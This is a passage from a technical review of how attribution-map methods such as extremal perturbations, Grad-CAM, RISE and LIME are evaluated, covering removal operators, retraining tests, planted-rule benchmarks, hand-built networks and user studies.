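| Operator | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

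Ra-NEM leads under every operator, though its lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur. However, Ra-NEM's training picked at random among the same three operators, so this is not a held-out test. The comparison also leaves out NEMt, which came closest to Ra-NEM on this classifier in the main comparison.

Møller and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on the operator but that the ranking of methods seems stable, which holds for first place but not for the order of the rivals. Integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253 in the main comparison, which used blur for insertion and black for deletion, but RISE is ahead on the same classifier with all three operators in the table above.

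Another of their experiments includes a held-out result. They trained further versions of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with only one operator each, then scored them with blur for insertion and black for deletion. The version trained only on noise was trained on neither of these operators, but it scored 0.465, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained on all three. Five training runs with identical settings on ResNet50 differed by up to 0.021, so a gap of 0.003 means little. The noise-only version also scored higher than NEMt, which scored 0.440.

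This is good evidence that Ra-NEM had not merely learnt the weaknesses of one operator, but the test covered only one classifier and used the same scores. Ra-NEM is also a favourable case, because a network trained on 10,000 images is less able to exploit quirks of a single image. TRACE, which searches separately for each image, lost about a fifth of its score when Wang and Wang changed only the output they measured, from logits to probabilities.

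### Why the best ranking depends on the operator

A ranking tuned to one removal operator can do worse under another, even for the linear model with output $\sum_u w_u x_u$. If the operator replaces feature $u$ with the value $r_u$, the best deletion ranking sorts the features by $w_u(x_u - r_u)$, largest first. Suppose two pixels have brightness 1.0 and 0.6 and weights 2 and 4. Replacing them with black (0) lowers the output by 2.0 and 2.4 respectively, so the best ranking deletes the second pixel first. Replacing them with mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 1.0 and 0.4, which reverses the order.

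*Back to the Baseline* works out which existing methods produce the best order for a linear model. When removed features are replaced with black, these are integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input, so a search for a better order could only tie with them. The paper's proof that the plain gradient is best under added random noise has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 adds 0.5 on average, so altering feature $u$ raises the output by $w_u/2$. The best deletion ranking therefore starts with the lowest weight, the reverse of the gradient's order. The error does not affect the paper's main point that the best ranking depends on the operator.

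The paper then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with 11 removal operators, including flat colours, noise, average colours, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the operator, while the ranking by insertion score changed much less. On a vision transformer with nine operators, the deletion ranking was just as unreliable, and the insertion ranking was less stable than on the ResNet50.

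*Back to the Baseline* offers an explanation for the stable insertion ranking that weakens the case for trusting insertion. At each step of both tests, the experimenters measured how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to it. The insertion test starts from an artificial picture, so it favours maps that quickly restore something the network can recognise, and the same maps tend to do this under every operator. A method that optimises insertion could keep its lead under many operators for this reason alone.

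*Back to the Baseline* tested 12 methods with 10 removal operators and found that their ranking still depended on the operator when the deletion score was subtracted from the insertion score. An earlier study had proposed this difference, which Ra-NEM's developers also report, as a more consistent measure. *Back to the Baseline* attributes the earlier study's more favourable result to a choice of operators that remove little information.

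There is also no obviously neutral operator to use for the final evaluation. By the paper's criteria, an operator should remove the information in a region and keep the image close to the training data, but the paper finds that existing operators trade off these two goals. The ResNet50 even assigned a class with high confidence to most of the supposedly blank images.

Filling the gaps with a generative model creates a different problem, because the model can put back what the evaluator removed. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If the evaluator removes the snow, the generative model paints new snow to match the rest of the scene, so the classifier's output hardly falls and a correct explanation gets a poor score. The paper's alternative is to search for a picture that produces almost no activity in the layer before the classifier's output, and to fill the gaps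 with that. This gives a better trade-off between the two aims, but each classifier needs its own picture.

### Changing every pixel slightly

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoided removal altogether. Their test begins with an adversarial example, in which every pixel has changed by only one of the 255 steps of brightness, in the direction that most damages the prediction:

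$$x^*_u = x_u + \tfrac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_u).$$

Here $g_u$ is the gradient of the network's loss with respect to pixel $u$. The evaluator skips images where this attack fails to change the predicted class. For the others, it restores the original pixels, starting with those with the highest rank in the map, and calculates the area under the class-probability curve.

Because the changes are small, the image stays close to the original throughout. The probability rose or stayed level in 96.7 per cent of the steps, compared with 67.1 per cent for insertion on a black image. Nieradzik and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods and two controls (a random map and an edge detector) on 15 combinations of network and data set. The table shows some of the average scores. ReciproCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM.

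| Map | Adversarial test (higher is better) | Insertion on a blurred image (higher is better) | Deletion with black (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.562 | 0.707 | 0.295 |
| Plain gradient | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.293 |
| ReciproCAM | 0.495 | 0.794 | 0.273 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.477 | 0.786 | 0.310 |
| Edge detector | 0.315 | 0.564 | 0.332 |
| Random map | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.302 |

The plain gradient ranked second in the new test but last of the 14 methods on insertion with blur. ReciproCAM ranked fourth in the new test and first on insertion with blur. Changing the operator can therefore reorder methods substantially, even when none of them has optimised a score.

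The controls support the new test, which ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. Deletion ranked the random map last in only two combinations, and on average scored it better than Grad-CAM.

However, the test has its own bias. For such small changes, restoring pixel $u$ lowers the loss by about $|g_u|/255$, so the best ranking roughly sorts the pixels by gradient size, which is what a plain gradient map shows. SmoothGrad, which scored best, averages such gradients over noisy copies of the image. The test therefore resembles its two best methods, just as deleting single words resembles occlusion.

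Nieradzik and colleagues did not include a method that searches for a mask. If such a method did badly in their evaluation, the reason could be that its masks exploit the removal operator, or only that they do not look like gradients.

### Training a new network on the masked images

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests evaluate a map using a different network. The evaluator computes a map for every training and test image, removes the highest-ranked share of pixels from each image, and trains a new network on the altered images. The lower its accuracy, the better the maps. An artefact that confuses only the original network should lose its effect, because the new one has learnt from images with similar gaps. In this respect, ROAR looks like an ideal held-out test for masks optimised by search against a fixed model.

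However, the new network can also make up for the loss of real evidence. In the three-feature model, A and B are redundant. If the original model relied on A alone and the evaluator removed A, a new network could learn to use B and remain accurate. ROAR would give the correct explanation a low score, because it measures how much evidence about the class remains in the data, whether or not the original model used it.

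Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that blurring an attribution map usually improves its ROAR result, which is a problem when judging smooth masks. They blurred maps from several gradient-based methods, along with random and edge-detector maps. The blurring did not use the model or the image, so it could not add information about the model, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a related removal test that fills the gaps with noisy estimates.

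The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, choosing the area at random and without regard to how a model made its predictions. The retrained network's accuracy was 71.0 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2 per cent when they removed a single rectangle.

Smoothness restrictions, such as those in extremal perturbations, could therefore improve a method's ROAR result without making its masks more faithful. A method that scatters its highlighted pixels, as EQO does, would be at a disadvantage. The same bias makes AHA's narrow lead over TIS on ROAD harder to interpret, because AHA's training penalises isolated peaks in the map. A fair test would compare each mask with a random one of similar shape and size.

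Song and colleagues tested no method that searches for a mask, so their results do not show how such a method would perform. Running time is also an obstacle, because the test needs an explanation for every training image. TRACE's full search takes 200 seconds per image on ResNet-18. At that rate, explaining the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a small data set, would take almost four months on one machine. Ra-NEM takes 0.004 seconds per image and could explain them in a few minutes.

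### Teaching the model to handle missing words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, changed the model rather than the test. They argue that people expect an explanation to show what a model has learnt from its data, and that out-of-distribution inputs make the result depend partly on chance. Suppose that a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and that the explainer replaces a word with a special mask symbol. The symbol never occurred in the training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on chance factors such as the model's random starting weights, and so does any importance value calculated from that output.

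Their remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six data sets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

Hase and colleagues then searched for the best explanations of both the ordinary and the retrained models. Their algorithm, Parallel Local Search, looks for the best set of a given size:

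1. Choose a set of words at random and compute its score.
2. Swap a word in the set for one outside it. If the search has already tried the new set, keep swapping until it reaches one that is new.
3. Keep the new set if it scores better. Otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Stop after 100 sets.

The experimenters run ten such searches in parallel, which takes 1,000 runs of the model, and keep the best set. Unlike TRACE's annealing, the search never accepts a worse set. It also starts over for each size, so the sets need not be nested and do not form a ranking. To remove a word, the experimenters block the network's attention to it and leave the other words in their places.

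On short film-review sentences, where Hase and colleagues could check every possible set, the local search almost reached the optimum. With ordinary models, its comprehensiveness was 56.28 points out of 100, against a best possible 56.29 and 52.42 for LIME. The results for comprehensiveness on the other five data sets were:

| Data set | Local search, ordinary model | LIME, ordinary model | Local search, retrained model | LIME, retrained model |
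|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.95 | 82.18 | 86.18 | 75.34 |
| BoolQ | 72.78 | 52.02 | 47.80 | 36.25 |
| Evidence Inference | 56.31 | 47.60 | 38.71 | 33.97 |
| FEVER | 37.72 | 33.86 | 24.07 | 22.06 |
| MultiRC | 39.95 | 39.75 | 26.96 | 28.57 |

After retraining, the local search still beat LIME on four of the five data sets, though its lead shrank or disappeared on every data set except SNLI. On sufficiency, it beat LIME on all five with both kinds of model. However, the search needed enough computing time to beat LIME. When the four set sizes had to share 1,000 runs, LIME was clearly better on FEVER's long documents, scoring 33.86 on comprehensiveness with the ordinary models, against 25.81 for the search.

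A random search that tested 1,000 sets and kept the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On BoolQ, its comprehensiveness fell from 55.78 to 31.62 after retraining. Hase and colleagues attribute such drops to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find sets that push an ordinary model's confidence towards 0 or 1. Their explanation fits the shrinking lead of the local search, but the drops could also come from the retraining objective, which rewards the model for giving the original label even when 95 per cent of the words are missing. A model that has learnt to do this should lose less confidence when important words disappear, whether or not the earlier scores contained artefacts.

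The experiment by Hase and colleagues shows that a search can still outperform other methods when the model has been trained on incomplete texts. They searched again on each retrained model, with the same operator and score, so the experiment does not show that an explanation found on one model would score well on another. Scoring the original model's explanations on the retrained model would test this, but a poor score would be ambiguous because the retrained model may rely on different words.

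Retraining also does not make sufficiency the right measure of what a model used. Hase and colleagues discuss a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer, so a search may return only that digit, even though the model counted all the 8s and 1s. They argue that anyone dissatisfied with the best solution should change the objective rather than blame the search. Zhou and Shah agree, but this leaves open how to define an objective that captures what the model used.

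### Training the model to raise the scores

*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* goes a step further. It keeps an ordinary explainer, such as LIME or Grad-CAM, and trains the classifier so that the explainer's maps get better insertion and deletion scores. The method, called ID-ExpO, starts from a finished classifier and minimises

$$-\log f(x) - \frac{\lambda_1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\log i_k + \frac{\lambda_2}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\log\frac{d_k}{f(x)} + \lambda_3\sum_u a_u^2.$$

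Here $f$ is the probability of the correct class, $a_u$ is the map's value at pixel $u$, and $i_k$ and $d_k$ are the points on the insertion and deletion curves. The first term keeps the classifier accurate. The second raises the insertion curve, the third lowers the deletion curve relative to the original output, and the last prevents extreme values in the map. The sums stop after the top 30 or 50 per cent of pixels. A hard cut-off between kept and removed pixels would provide no gradient for training, so the method fades pixels in and out around the cut-off.

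On CIFAR-10 with Grad-CAM, both scores improved for 57.8 per cent of images, compared with 34.6 per cent after ordinary further training. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly when the experimenters gave it enough weight in choosing the settings and used the top 50 per cent of pixels. With the top 30 per cent, accuracy fell further, apparently because the classifier received too little of the image.

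A good score after such training means that the new classifier's output falls when the highlighted pixels are removed. It does not show that Grad-CAM has become a better explainer, since Grad-CAM has not changed, and it is not evidence about the original classifier. Hsia and colleagues raised comprehensiveness by changing only a model's response to incomplete texts. ID-ExpO's second and third terms also act on incomplete inputs, although the training may change how the classifier treats complete images too.

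ID-ExpO also risks encoding, because it trains the classifier on masks that come from its own explanations. The classifier could learn to react to the shape or position of a mask instead of the missing content. Hase and colleagues avoid this by removing words at random. The two methods also push comprehensiveness in opposite directions. Hase and colleagues reward the classifier for staying correct when words are missing, and comprehensiveness fell. ID-ExpO rewards it for losing confidence when the highlighted pixels are missing, and its deletion score improved, which means higher comprehensiveness if the original output is unchanged.

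One result suggests that ID-ExpO did more than teach the classifier such a code. On both image data sets, ID-ExpO also improved sensitivity-n, a measure that the training had not optimised. The test removes four randomly chosen blocks of the image and checks whether the output falls in proportion to the importance the map gave them. Because the blocks are random, their position cannot reveal what the map had highlighted. The test still relies on removal, though, so it does not show how the classifier handles complete images.

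### Transfers still to test

The most direct evidence of transfer comes from Ra-NEM, which was trained with noise alone and then tested with blur and black. Methods that tune a separate mask or ranking to each image have more freedom to exploit one operator, so they have more need of a test with an operator they were not tuned to. Wang and Wang ran TRACE's search again for each operator, but an evaluator could take a ranking tuned to black and score it with blur. This would take little compute, about 100 runs of the model per image.

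Changing the measure has produced mixed results so far. Zhou and Shah's beam search lost to LIME on some of the measures it had not optimised, and AHA's lead over TIS disappeared on the measure that fades out unimportant parts of the image. Nieradzik and colleagues' adversarial test and ROAR would be harder tests for optimised masks, but each favours a certain kind of map, so interpreting a win or loss would require controls.

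## Tests whose answer the explainer cannot see

Changing the removal operator makes a score harder to exploit, but a developer can always add the new operator to the search, as Ra-NEM's developers did with black, blur and noise. Ordinary accuracy tests avoid this problem because the classifier never receives the test labels. Zhou and Shah point out that in deletion and insertion tests, the explainer has access to everything used to compute the score.

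In some tests, the evaluator knows which features the model relies on and the explainer does not. The explainer can still search for the explanation with the highest comprehensiveness, but it cannot select explanations for agreement with the hidden answer. If comprehensiveness had nothing to do with what the model uses, the best-scoring explanation would probably agree with that answer no better than chance. Close agreement is therefore evidence for both the method and the score. The test stops providing this evidence if developers adjust their methods to it, as Walker and colleagues did when they tuned MDA on hand-drawn object outlines.

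### Planting a rule in film reviews

Nobody has a complete list of the words that an ordinary language model relies on, so Zhou and Shah changed the training data to give the model a planted rule. They first gave each sentence from their film reviews a random label, so that the original words no longer predicted it. Then they altered the text to match the new label in one of three ways:

| Alteration | Examples for label 0 | Examples for label 1 |
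|---|---|---|
| Insert a word at the beginning or end | "terrible", "awful" | "excellent", "great" |
| Insert a sentence at the beginning or end | "A total waste of time." | "I like this movie." |
| Replace common words and punctuation throughout | "a", "in", "he", full stop | "the", "on", "she", comma |

The replacements changed 27 per cent of the words on average. Each alteration had a two-sided version, which changed texts with either label, and a one-sided version, which changed only texts with label 1.

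If $W$ is the set of planted words, precision is the share of them that the explainer places among its top $|W|$ words. The other measure, normalised rank, is the position of the lowest-ranked planted word divided by the number of words in the text, so lower is better. Suppose a text has 25 words, five of them planted, and an explainer ranks four of the planted words at the top and the fifth in 20th place. Its precision is 4/5 = 0.8. Its normalised rank is 20/25 = 0.8, far from the best possible value of 5/25 = 0.2.

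Single inserted words were too easy to separate the best methods. LIME, occlusion and the beam search, which looks for the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, found the planted word every time. The other two alterations were harder. Each cell gives precision (higher is better), then normalised rank (lower is better):

| Explanation | Sentence, one-sided | Sentence, two-sided | Replacement, one-sided | Replacement, two-sided |
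|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.92, 0.38 | 0.67, 0.64 | 0.54, 0.73 | 0.60, 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.84, 0.32 | 0.72, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.71 | 0.63, 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.75, 0.98 | 0.61, 0.83 | 0.62, 0.68 | 0.65, 0.67 |
| Occlusion | 0.79, 0.42 | 0.72, 0.59 | 0.40, 0.85 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.76 | 0.48, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.74 |
| Plain gradient | 0.77, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.37 | 0.51, 0.74 | 0.50, 0.75 |
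| Random ranking | 0.24, 0.88 | 0.25, 0.89 | 0.28, 0.85 | 0.27, 0.85 |

The beam search had the best precision on one-sided sentences, at 0.92 against 0.84 for LIME. It was only third there on normalised rank, so it usually put most of the planted words at the top but left at least one further down. It did not lead on the other three tasks, and on two-sided sentences its precision was fourth of the six methods.

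The search clearly found real evidence, because its precision was nearly twice that of a random ranking on one-sided replacement and more than twice on every other task. But a better score did not reliably mean better recovery of the rule. The plain gradient had the worst combined score of the six methods in Zhou and Shah's main comparison but the best normalised rank on both versions of the sentence task.

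### Why the search did best on one-sided sentences

In the one-sided version, a model can tell the labels apart by checking whether a planted sentence is present. Removing the sentence reverses the prediction, because the text then looks like a training example with the other label. Keeping only the sentence preserves the prediction. Comprehensiveness rewards the first effect and sufficiency rewards the second, so the planted rule closely matches what the search optimises.

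The match is worse in the two-sided version. Every training text contains a planted sentence, so a text without one resembles neither label. Turning a text with "I like this movie." into a typical example of the other label would require inserting "A total waste of time.", but a removal test only deletes words. Similarly, deleting "the" does not put "a" in its place. Zhou and Shah attribute the weaker results on these tasks to this mismatch. Unfamiliar inputs may also have worsened the results. The model never learnt what to predict when all the planted words are missing, so a search can raise its score with any words that happen to affect the output.

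When a text in the one-sided tasks has no planted sentence, the model predicts label 0 because that sentence is absent. No attribution map can show this by highlighting words, so Zhou and Shah left these texts out of the results.

### Rules that the model only partly learns

Planted-rule tests assume that the model has learnt the whole rule. This is doubtful for the replacement task, where articles, pronouns and punctuation all signal the same label. A model that uses only the articles could correctly label almost every text that contains one. An explainer that correctly highlighted only the articles would then get a low precision, because the evaluation also counts the pronouns and commas. Some of the low figures in the table may therefore reflect what the models learnt rather than how well the methods explained them.

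Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that a network can ignore features that matter for the label and still fit its training data. They trained a network on images they had made, in which objects at the centre and at the edge both mattered for the label. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but used only the objects at the edge.

To avoid the problem, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand. Their main network identifies which of several known colours covers the most pixels in an image. It is built from the standard operation $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. For whole numbers $x$, the expression

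$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

equals 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Two such units can detect an exact value $n$:

$$I_n(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>n-1}(x)-I_{>n}(x)\big).$$

A pixel has the target colour if its red, green and blue values all match, so the network adds the outputs of the three detectors, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a coloured patch therefore matters, and all pixels of the same colour matter equally. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, so it is about the size of a small trained classifier.

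The extremal perturbations of Fong and colleagues, which are found by optimising a mask, had high recall but low precision on this network. The masks covered most of the pixels that counted towards the class, but also many that did not. Zhang and colleagues had blurred the correct answer to be fair to smooth maps, so soft edges alone are unlikely to explain the extra pixels. The method still passed their test, which required at least 0.5 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Grad-CAM and Information Bottleneck Attribution also passed, and the latter came closest to the correct answer.

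The hand-built network can also be used to check the insertion and deletion scores themselves. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by each score and by agreement with the known answer. The correlation with the known-answer ranking was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. They then added channels that react to any unfamiliar colour and disturb the counts through random connections, to imitate how a trained network behaves on out-of-distribution inputs. The correlation fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion.

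With the disturbed network, the insertion score would have been almost useless for choosing the most accurate method, and no better as a target to optimise. But Zhang and colleagues set how strongly the network reacts to unfamiliar colours, and a real classifier may be much less erratic. Some of the disagreement could also come from the measures, because agreement with the known answer depends on the size of the values in a map, while insertion and deletion use only their order.

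*Hide and Seek* (2026) handles partly learnt rules differently, by measuring how much each model relies on a planted shortcut. It compares classifiers trained on data containing the shortcut at four different rates. The more a classifier relies on the shortcut, the lower its accuracy on clean images, so a good explainer should give the real content less importance as that accuracy falls. On a set of portraits, a method called PCBM did the opposite, with a correlation of −0.84. When the shortcut was always present, the classifier's accuracy on clean images collapsed, but PCBM gave the real content very large weights. PCBM fits a simpler substitute model to human concepts and does not search for a mask, so this result is not evidence about score-maximising methods. The same design would suit those methods well, because it requires only that reliance on the shortcut changes by a known amount,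 not that the model follows the rule perfectly.

### Patches made to have a known effect

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, left a trained ImageNet classifier unchanged and made inputs for it. They started from an image of random noise and optimised small patches until each had the effect they wanted. Suppose that patch $P$ produces class A, and that patch $Q$ should produce class B without affecting class A. If $f$ is the output for class A and $\ell_B$ is low when $Q$ produces class B, the program minimises

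$$\ell_B(Q) + \big(f(P,Q)-f(P)\big)^2 + \big(f(Q)-f(\varnothing)\big)^2,$$

where $\varnothing$ is the noise without any patch. The last two terms make $Q$ irrelevant to class A whether or not $P$ is present. An explanation of class A should then ignore $Q$.

The table shows four tests of this kind, and extremal perturbations have both the best and some of the worst results:

| Method | Importance given to an irrelevant patch (lower is better) | Overlap between the maps for two classes, each with its own patch (lower is better) | Similarity of maps when only one class has a patch (lower is better) | Correlation between the importance of two redundant patches (higher is better) |
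|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| Information Bottleneck Attribution | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 | 0.310 |

Extremal perturbations were the best of nine methods at ignoring the irrelevant patch and at switching to the right patch when the class being explained changed. The optimisation clearly helped here, because it looks for whatever keeps the output high, and a patch with no effect cannot do that. However, Khakzar and colleagues define irrelevance by the effect of adding or removing the patch, so the test favours methods that work by removal.

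The third test included only the patch for class A, but the explanation was for class B, on which the patch had no effect. Extremal perturbations still highlighted the patch. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that removal methods select the only predictive feature in an image even if it predicts another class. The fixed area may contribute, because the method must return a region of the required size even when the image contains no evidence for the class.

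In the last test, either of two patches was enough for the full output. Extremal perturbations usually highlighted only one, as the negative correlation shows, because the method searches for a small sufficient region and one patch is already sufficient. Khakzar and colleagues would prefer the importance to be split equally. The mask could satisfy a user who wants one sufficient region, but it would mislead someone who wants to know everything the model can rely on.

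### Parts of an image that cannot matter

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, block the influence of some pixels completely. In their test, called DiFull, they arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid, pass each one separately through the network's convolutional layers and give each its own classification head. The output for the top-left photograph then cannot depend on the other three. If $a_u^+$ is the positive importance that a map gives to pixel $u$, its score for that photograph is

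$$\frac{\sum_{u \in \text{top left}} a_u^+}{\sum_{u \in \text{grid}} a_u^+}.$$

The best score is 1, and a map that spreads importance evenly scores 0.25. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, so the test detects methods that highlight everything typical of the class, whether or not it influenced the output.

Gradient methods did almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering only disconnected pixels does not change the output. Grad-CAM often highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. RISE did poorly, although it had the best insertion score when Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both the method and the score. Its random masks reveal pixels from several photographs at once, so irrelevant pixels get some of the credit for a high output.

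Rao and colleagues did not test a method that optimises a mask. A method that penalises every pixel its mask keeps should do well, since disconnected pixels increase the penalty and add nothing to the output. A method with a fixed mask area could fail simply because the area is too large. A mask that must keep 40 per cent of the grid has to include some disconnected pixels, because the relevant photograph covers only 25 per cent.

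Even a perfect DiFull result would not rule out artefacts, the main concern about optimised masks. Rao and colleagues note that DiFull cannot judge whether a map is correct within the relevant photograph. A mask that triggered the classifier with an artefact in the top-left corner would get full marks as long as it stayed in that corner. DiFull can therefore prove that some importance is misplaced, but not that the rest is right. To test for artefacts, researchers would need to know which features inside the photograph matter, as they do with the hand-built network, and use a model that responds to masks as a real classifier does.

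### Extremal perturbations in front of people

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) presents its controlled test as a check to run before a study with people, not as a substitute for one. People can test whether an explanation helps them with a task, and even the best map is no use to them if it does not. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) defines plausibility as how convincing people find an explanation. This differs from usefulness, because a convincing map may lead its users to the wrong decision.

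Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users to decide whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also saw one of four aids: a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, a map from a program that highlights the most prominent object, or three similar training pictures with the predicted label. The object-highlighting program does not use the classifier, so its maps cannot explain the decision. Each user judged 30 pictures, not counting practice and attention checks. The classifier had labelled a third of the study's pictures correctly and a third wrongly, and the remaining third were adversarial examples that it also got wrong.

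| Shown with the confidence | Users' accuracy on ImageNet | Users' accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object highlighter | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, users who saw extremal perturbations did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence. For dog pictures without adversarial changes, users who saw extremal perturbations recognised correct labels slightly more often (79.0 against 75.1 per cent) but noticed wrong ones less often (32.5 against 41.7 per cent). They accepted 73 per cent of the labels, compared with 67 per cent for users who saw only the confidence. The maps seem to have made the labels more believable without helping people to judge them.

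The maps may still have been faithful. A map could correctly show that the classifier relied on a dog's head without helping someone who cannot tell the two breeds apart by their heads. Better decisions would not have shown that the maps were faithful. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results to match the normal mix of easy and hard ImageNet pictures, all three kinds of map improved accuracy over showing the confidence alone, even the object highlighter's maps, which contain no information about the classifier.

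Nguyen and colleagues also compared users' accuracy with three automatic scores that check whether a map overlaps with a box people drew around the object. For extremal perturbations, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The researchers conclude that such scores are a poor guide to usefulness. Only about two people saw each picture with each kind of explanation, so the accuracy measured for each picture was very imprecise, which would weaken any correlation. None of the three was a deletion or insertion score, so the study does not show whether those predict usefulness any better.

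The study's 11 machine-learning experts did not see extremal perturbations. Five worked with Grad-CAM and reached 68.0 per cent accuracy, while six worked with similar pictures and reached 76.7 per cent. These groups are very small. All the users also received only brief training, and longer practice with the maps might have changed the results.

Asking people to predict what the model will do tests faithfulness more closely. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports a study in which people predicted how a classifier would respond when part of a picture was covered. People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps or the optimised masks of I-GOS did slightly worse than people shown no explanation. A graph of several sufficient regions, which also showed what happened when one or two patches were missing, raised accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent. The pictures had more than one sufficient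 region, so a single mask was bound to be incomplete. The graph also had an advantage because it showed how the classifier responded to pictures much like those in the questions. In several other studies by the same research group, simple heatmaps increased people's trust in a network but did not help them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

### Printed characters on chest X-rays

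Finding an unknown fault in a model is a practical test whose answer is hidden from both the explainer and its developers. The iGOS++ paper applied its optimised masks to a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. For some of these images, the mask highlighted characters printed in a corner rather than the lungs. A low-resolution Grad-CAM map highlighted only the general chest area.

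*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes two follow-up tests. In the first, the network still predicted COVID-19 when shown an image in which only the printed character was sharp and the chest was blurred. In the second, the researchers removed the characters from the data, and the resulting classifiers did significantly better on new images.

The blurred image is the weaker confirmation because it repeats part of the iGOS++ search, which looks for regions that keep the output high when the rest of the picture is blurred. The character may also have mattered only once the chest was blurred. The improvement after cleaning the data is more convincing because it depends on neither the mask nor the blur. It shows that the characters had been harming the classifier, but not that every map highlighting them was right. A more direct check would be to add the same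 character to X-rays of healthy patients, leave the chest sharp and see whether the prediction changed.

The method was also well suited to finding this fault, because a printed character is a small, separate mark that can push the output towards one class by itself. Such a mark resembles the one-sided planted sentences on which Zhou and Shah's search did best. The method would have more difficulty exposing a network that relied on, for example, the overall contrast of an X-ray, because contrast is not confined to one region that a mask could keep or remove.

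One successful case also does not show how often such masks point to a fault that does not exist or miss a real one, which a hospital would need to know to decide how much to trust them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most research on shortcuts for examining maps one image at a time without statistical tests over the whole data set. Its own method divides each image into blocks, ranks them by importance, and tests whether the rankings differ between models by more than chance. Applying such a test to masks from classifiers trained with and without the printed characters could show whether the masks point to the corner of the X-ray consistently or only in a few striking examples.
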